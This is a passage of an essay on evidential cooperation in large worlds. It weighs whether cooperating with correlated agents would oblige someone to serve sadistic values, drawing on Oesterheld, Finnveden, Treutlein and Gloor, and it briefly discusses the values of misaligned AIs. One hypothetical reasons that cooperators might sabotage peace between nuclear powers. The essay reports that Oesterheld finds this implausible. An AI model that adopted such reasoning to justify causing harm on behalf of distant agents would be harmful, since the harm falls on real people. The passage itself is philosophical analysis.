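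Suppose A is in k's position, and i and j are two factions that want different kinds of suffering. ECL then harms A just because others practise it, even if she stays out. Finnveden tentatively suggests that k might help i and j anyway, because doing so would be evidence that they will give something back, which would reduce k's loss from $2 to $1.50. He isn't sure that k could reasonably believe this. To limit her losses, A would be helping two groups of sadists, although nobody had threatened her.

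Treutlein gives a similar example, in which a third player gets 15 if everyone pursues their own goals but only 5 if the other two cooperate. He proposes setting each participant's baseline at the best it can achieve if the others form whichever efficient coalitions are worst for it, which lowers the third player's baseline from 15 to 5. His proposal removes outright threats, but participants can expect worse terms if others' cooperation would hurt them.

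### Keeping a deal after bad news

So far A has judged each deal by what she expects to gain from it. Oesterheld uses an example about cake to ask what participants should do if they later learn they have lost.

Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each will receive two buttons for a machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. One button sends a portion of cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends a portion 20% larger to the other agent. Each can press only one button, and their decisions correlate perfectly. Since their situations are symmetrical today, they settle on maximising the unweighted sum of their utilities, so all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes.

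Suppose a portion of an agent's preferred flavour is worth 2, a portion of the other flavour is worth 1, and both flavours are equally likely. The plan is then worth 2.2 to each agent in expectation, compared with 1.5 if both always kept their own portions and 1.8 if they always sent cake to each other. The next day they learn that the machine makes vanilla. If agent 1 keeps to the plan, she gets nothing. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the plan on the first day and be updateless, which means keeping to the policy they would have chosen before learning such facts.

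A similar arrangement can turn case two into case one. Suppose A and S know that only one of the two kinds of suffering is possible anywhere in the universe, and consider each equally likely. They agree that both will produce the first kind if it is possible, and that neither will produce the second kind if that is possible instead. A expects to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5, and S expects to gain ½ × 5 − ½ × 2 = 1.5. Then they discover that only the first kind is possible. If A is updateless, she still produces a unit of suffering worth −1 to her and +5 to S, even though she will get nothing in return.

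This is much harder to accept than the original case two, where A could still expect to prevent more suffering than she allowed. Treutlein's requirement that a trade be worthwhile by an updateless agent's prior beliefs gives her some protection. If A never had reason to think that S could offer her anything, updatelessness doesn't oblige her to serve S.

She would lose this protection if she also disregarded her knowledge of her own values. Oesterheld mentions Harsanyi's argument that we should choose weights as if we didn't know which position we would occupy, and says that updatelessness gives it some extra appeal. If A imagines that she is equally likely to be A or S, the suffering in case one is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = +2 to her on the scales given, and she should produce it. But she was updateless about which kind of suffering is possible because that policy served her own values better,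 and those values give her no reason to want what she would have wanted as a sadist. She can therefore be updateless about her circumstances without being updateless about her values.

Such bad news may also be rare. If A learns only that the second kind of suffering is impossible in her own world, S can still reciprocate by holding back in other worlds. The news has to concern the universe as a whole, and Oesterheld doubts that we will learn enough about it to shift the weights much. He still recommends persuading potential cooperators to become updateless before they get such information. This advice is riskier for A than for someone sharing a cake, because if the news is bad, she will have committed to causing suffering even though she knows that doing so won't prevent any.

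## How common abhorrent values may be and how to act without knowing

How often A would have to make such sacrifices depends on premise 4, the claim that some of the agents whose choices correlate with ours hold abhorrent values. It also depends on how much influence those values have in total, because one sadist among a trillion cooperators would hardly ever change a decision.

### What gives a value influence

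A value has more influence in the compromise if more cooperating agents hold it and if those agents have more resources. Oesterheld warns that unless gains from trade are proportional to the resources contributed, someone with very common values might have little reason to join, because others who share them are already taking part. But proportional gains would make a billionaire's interests count for orders of magnitude more than a beggar's, which he expects most people to consider unethical. Similarly, one pro-suffering agent in control of a galaxy could count for more than a planet of opponents.

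Agents who hold the opposite value reduce an abhorrent value's influence. In the earlier example of an act of cruelty, where opponents of suffering outweigh sadists by 99 to 1, doubling the sadists' weight would raise the score only from −980 to −970. Sadists who are so heavily outnumbered could influence decisions only where they care much more than their opponents do.

Only the values of agents who cooperate count, and these agents may not be typical of their civilisations. Oesterheld suggests that cooperation matters more to people whose values differ strongly from the mainstream. CLR similarly expects people whose priorities partly oppose everyone else's to think about cooperation more and perhaps discover ECL earlier. Sadists might therefore be more common among cooperators than in the general population, although their poor prospects in any compromise would discourage them from joining.

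The humans most likely to accept ECL don't fit this pattern. In surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers, many of whom take non-causal decision theories seriously, Oesterheld finds much more concern for animals than is usual in Western countries. He considers this very weak evidence about other civilisations, since it may reflect accidents in how these ideas spread on Earth.

### Shared concerns and local ones

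Oesterheld argues that cooperation tends to favour concerns that many agents share. Imagine agents who all care about justice, welfare and freedom, but who also have concerns that others don't share, such as loyalty to their own tribe. They can gain by moving resources from the local concerns to the shared ones. Oesterheld gives no numbers, but suppose that ten civilisations have 10 units of resources each. Each civilisation values a unit spent on welfare anywhere at 1, a unit spent on its own traditions at 2, and a unit spent on anyone else's traditions at 0. Each gets a value of 20 if they all spend everything on their own traditions, and 100 if they all spend everything on welfare.

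This helps A if opposition to suffering is widely shared and cruelty is mostly local. Oesterheld thinks that nearly everyone regards suffering, war and premature death as bad. Finnveden suggests in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* that a good future may have to satisfy many complicated and specifically human wishes, whereas suffering may be enough to make a future bad. More aliens might therefore share our concern about suffering than our idea of utopia. If ten times as many did, but their decisions correlated with ours half as much, work against suffering would become five times as valuable. This leaves out agents who want suffering. If there were one for every ten opponents, equally correlated with us, the factor would fall to 4.5.

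Outsiders who want to preserve other cultures' traditions might still support local cruelty. Oesterheld thinks this preference is usually weak and is outweighed when it conflicts with other values. Few people would argue that human sacrifices should continue for the sake of tradition. His impression is that most people in Western countries would also favour abolishing bullfighting, although most don't care enough about animals to become vegetarians. Local values also often have opposites. Many people like Marxism, the United States or Islam, but many dislike them, so it isn't clear that any of them would count as good under the compromise.

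He doesn't think the case is conclusive. It assumes that an agent's values are a simple weighted sum of shared and local concerns, but most people may care almost entirely about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. Agents might also protect their local values from losing influence in a compromise. Agents with only local concerns lose when resources move to shared ones, and a sadist who wants only suffering could be one of them.

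Widely shared values can also be abhorrent. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, but his example of such agents is "innocent" ones who can reciprocate. A wish for the guilty to suffer might be common among species that evolved to punish cheats, though he does not discuss this. Such a wish would be much harder to dismiss as rare than a taste for torture would be.

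Indifference to suffering may be more common still. Oesterheld imagines billions of happy, law-abiding, art-producing extraterrestrials who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones every year. Agents who care only about the intelligent ones would rate this civilisation very highly. A might find these agents' values almost as bad as S's, even though they don't want suffering for its own sake.

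### Evidence from human psychology

There is almost no research on how humans care about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld turns to research on how they care about other distant things. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things in a similarly abstract way, whether the distance is temporal, spatial or social.

Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, ran eight studies in which a total of 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first three studies, the change was successful action on climate change, more relaxed abortion laws or legal marijuana. In the other five, it was greater power for various religious groups. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems (such as crime), its development (such as technology), and people's character and values. The researchers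 then compared these ratings with the participants' present attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician.

People tended to support a change if they thought it would make society warmer and more moral. This expected benevolence was the only dimension consistently and uniquely associated with their attitudes across contexts. If distant agents judge our society in the same way, they will want us to be kind, and few of them will side with sadists.

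That condition is very uncertain, because the participants were all human and were thinking about human society a few decades ahead. Oesterheld adds that the researchers didn't ask for a judgement of overall welfare, so participants may have cared about character only as a sign of something else. He also notes that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and he uses these as an illustration, not as a guide to action.

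Even if the result holds for other species, "moral" can mean very different things. Oesterheld contrasts a devout Jain with a devout Salafist Muslim. Someone who wants sinners to suffer might think a society is more moral if it punishes them harshly. According to Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), the effect can also work against a reform. For example, a persuasive argument that legal marijuana would make people less moral might turn the public against it.

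### Misaligned AIs

Evolved beings may not hold most of the power in the universe. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create AIs more intelligent than themselves. Some of these AIs may be misaligned, meaning their values are very different from those their makers intended. Some proponents of ECL expect the values of misaligned AIs to be spread more evenly over all possible values than those of evolved beings. If so, we could infer little about the values of misaligned AIs from human psychology.

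A perfectly even spread of values would not favour pro-suffering ones, although this argument doesn't come from the ECL literature. Every utility function that counts suffering as good has a counterpart that counts it as equally bad, and an even spread makes the two equally likely. Most possible values would presumably not concern suffering at all. If a million AIs cared about suffering, and each was independently as likely to want it as to oppose it, one side would typically outnumber the other by only about a thousand. Evolved agents could then decide the balance even if they had only a small share of the total weight.

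But a more even spread need not be perfectly even. A failed attempt to make an AI care about suffering might leave it with a distorted or even reversed version of that concern. And although the two sides cancel in the sum, an even spread could include many more pro-suffering agents than we would expect from human psychology, and some of them might want deals like case two.

However, evidential cooperation may give us little reason to support the values of misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about what these AIs decide than about what evolved aliens decide, because the AIs' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

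### What to do in the meantime

Oesterheld argues that our ignorance about other values doesn't justify simply pursuing our own, because we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth agreed, we might have reason to give our shared values priority. But people here disagree, and nobody has grounds to assume that their own side is unusually well represented elsewhere. He accepts that a value system will affect our decisions less if we are very uncertain what it favours. This limits the influence of obscure values, but the wish for suffering is unfortunately easy to understand.

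He recommends steps that help a wide range of value systems, such as encouraging moral pluralism. A utilitarian who cares only about welfare, for example, should give some weight to other concerns. He also advises against promoting some values at the expense of others. If you try to make your civilisation care more about suffering and less about nature or happiness, you should expect agents with the opposite priorities to do the reverse in theirs.

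He makes an exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average among cooperators, saying it may be somewhat beneficial to pull them towards that average. A would be glad to do this on a planet of torturers, but on an unusually compassionate planet, following the same advice would mean making people less compassionate.

Oesterheld also favours promoting moral reflection, since agents probably want others to act on considered values more often than on unconsidered ones. He isn't sure that this would bring people closer to the compromise, because moral debate can also polarise them. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation on Earth too, but describes a case in which this could be wrong. If the survivors of a nuclear war would become hardened to violence, and many distant agents wanted societies to have such values, then cooperators should sabotage peace between nuclear powers.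 He doesn't find this plausible, partly because it depends on many unlikely assumptions.

Perhaps his most important recommendation is to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory, so that they can work out the compromise themselves. If people instead built the compromise directly into an AI's goals and ECL turned out not to work, the AI would serve alien values and get nothing in return. An AI that had adopted ECL through its own reasoning could stop cooperating if it discovered that there was nobody to cooperate with.

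Finnveden also expects future actors to be better placed to apply ECL, because they will know more about other value systems and will decide directly what to do with the universe. He estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to get misaligned AI to treat alien civilisations better. His *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* suggests trying to avoid giving AIs values that make them spiteful or unwilling to compromise.

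Leaving the details to future AIs only postpones the objection. They would have to decide whether to exclude pro-suffering values, which baseline to use and whether to accept deals like the one in case two. They might be able to carry out their decisions across a galaxy, and anyone who helped make them cooperative would share some responsibility for the result. Waiting could still help, since the AIs might learn that pro-suffering values have almost no influence.

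A would also have reason to care about the values such an AI starts with. Oesterheld points out that if m equally powerful civilisations cooperate, each has about a 1/m share of influence over the values that m AIs pursue. Together, these shares equal full control over one AI, so making an AI care about suffering matters as much as it would without cooperation.

### Cooperating by rule of thumb

People who want to act on ECL now need rules simple enough to follow. In CLR's commentary, Lukas Gloor gives the example of helping other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not harming them when there is little to gain. He also advises against trying to include every value system, since comparing your options under three hundred value systems takes much more effort than comparing them under three.

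He would start with values we can observe on Earth and weight them by the number and influence of their proponents who are interested in ECL. He would even out the weights to correct for accidents of history, and give low priority to projects through which participants would harm one another. Each person would look for what they are best placed to do, sometimes choosing at random which less familiar value system to study.

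Pro-suffering values would probably get little attention under this procedure, even if nobody excluded them out of disapproval, because very few people can both want suffering for its own sake and be interested in ECL. But Gloor also thinks we should include any value system from which we expect large gains, and the correction for historical accidents could give pro-suffering values more weight than they have on Earth. If we mostly help the values we know, we should also expect other civilisations to help the values they know, which could include sadism in some civilisations.

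Gloor's warning about comparative advantage applies even when the trading partners are much less disturbing. He imagines the followers of "Complicatedism", a value system that is hard to benefit. They support a project that most participants want but that is slightly bad by their own values, and they expect whoever is best placed to help Complicatedism to be equally conscientious. But if they never check whether they themselves could help other rare or complicated value systems, they have little reason to expect anyone to do this for them. They may then make things worse by their own values and get nothing in return. If A made this mistake while causing suffering on S's behalf, the harm would fall on other people.

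A takes less risk by working on projects that several value systems favour, including A's own, although Gloor thinks trades based on comparative advantage could bring especially large gains. Gloor denies that the high stakes if ECL works create a strong wager for taking the greater risk, because having more helpers also means having more values to help.

He also thought it quite likely that his own reasoning was misguided in important ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the early research on ECL, but its *Overview* of work on the subject states that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. The Center therefore no longer prioritises the questions A would need to answer before harming anyone for S's sake, though this doesn't mean it has rejected ECL.
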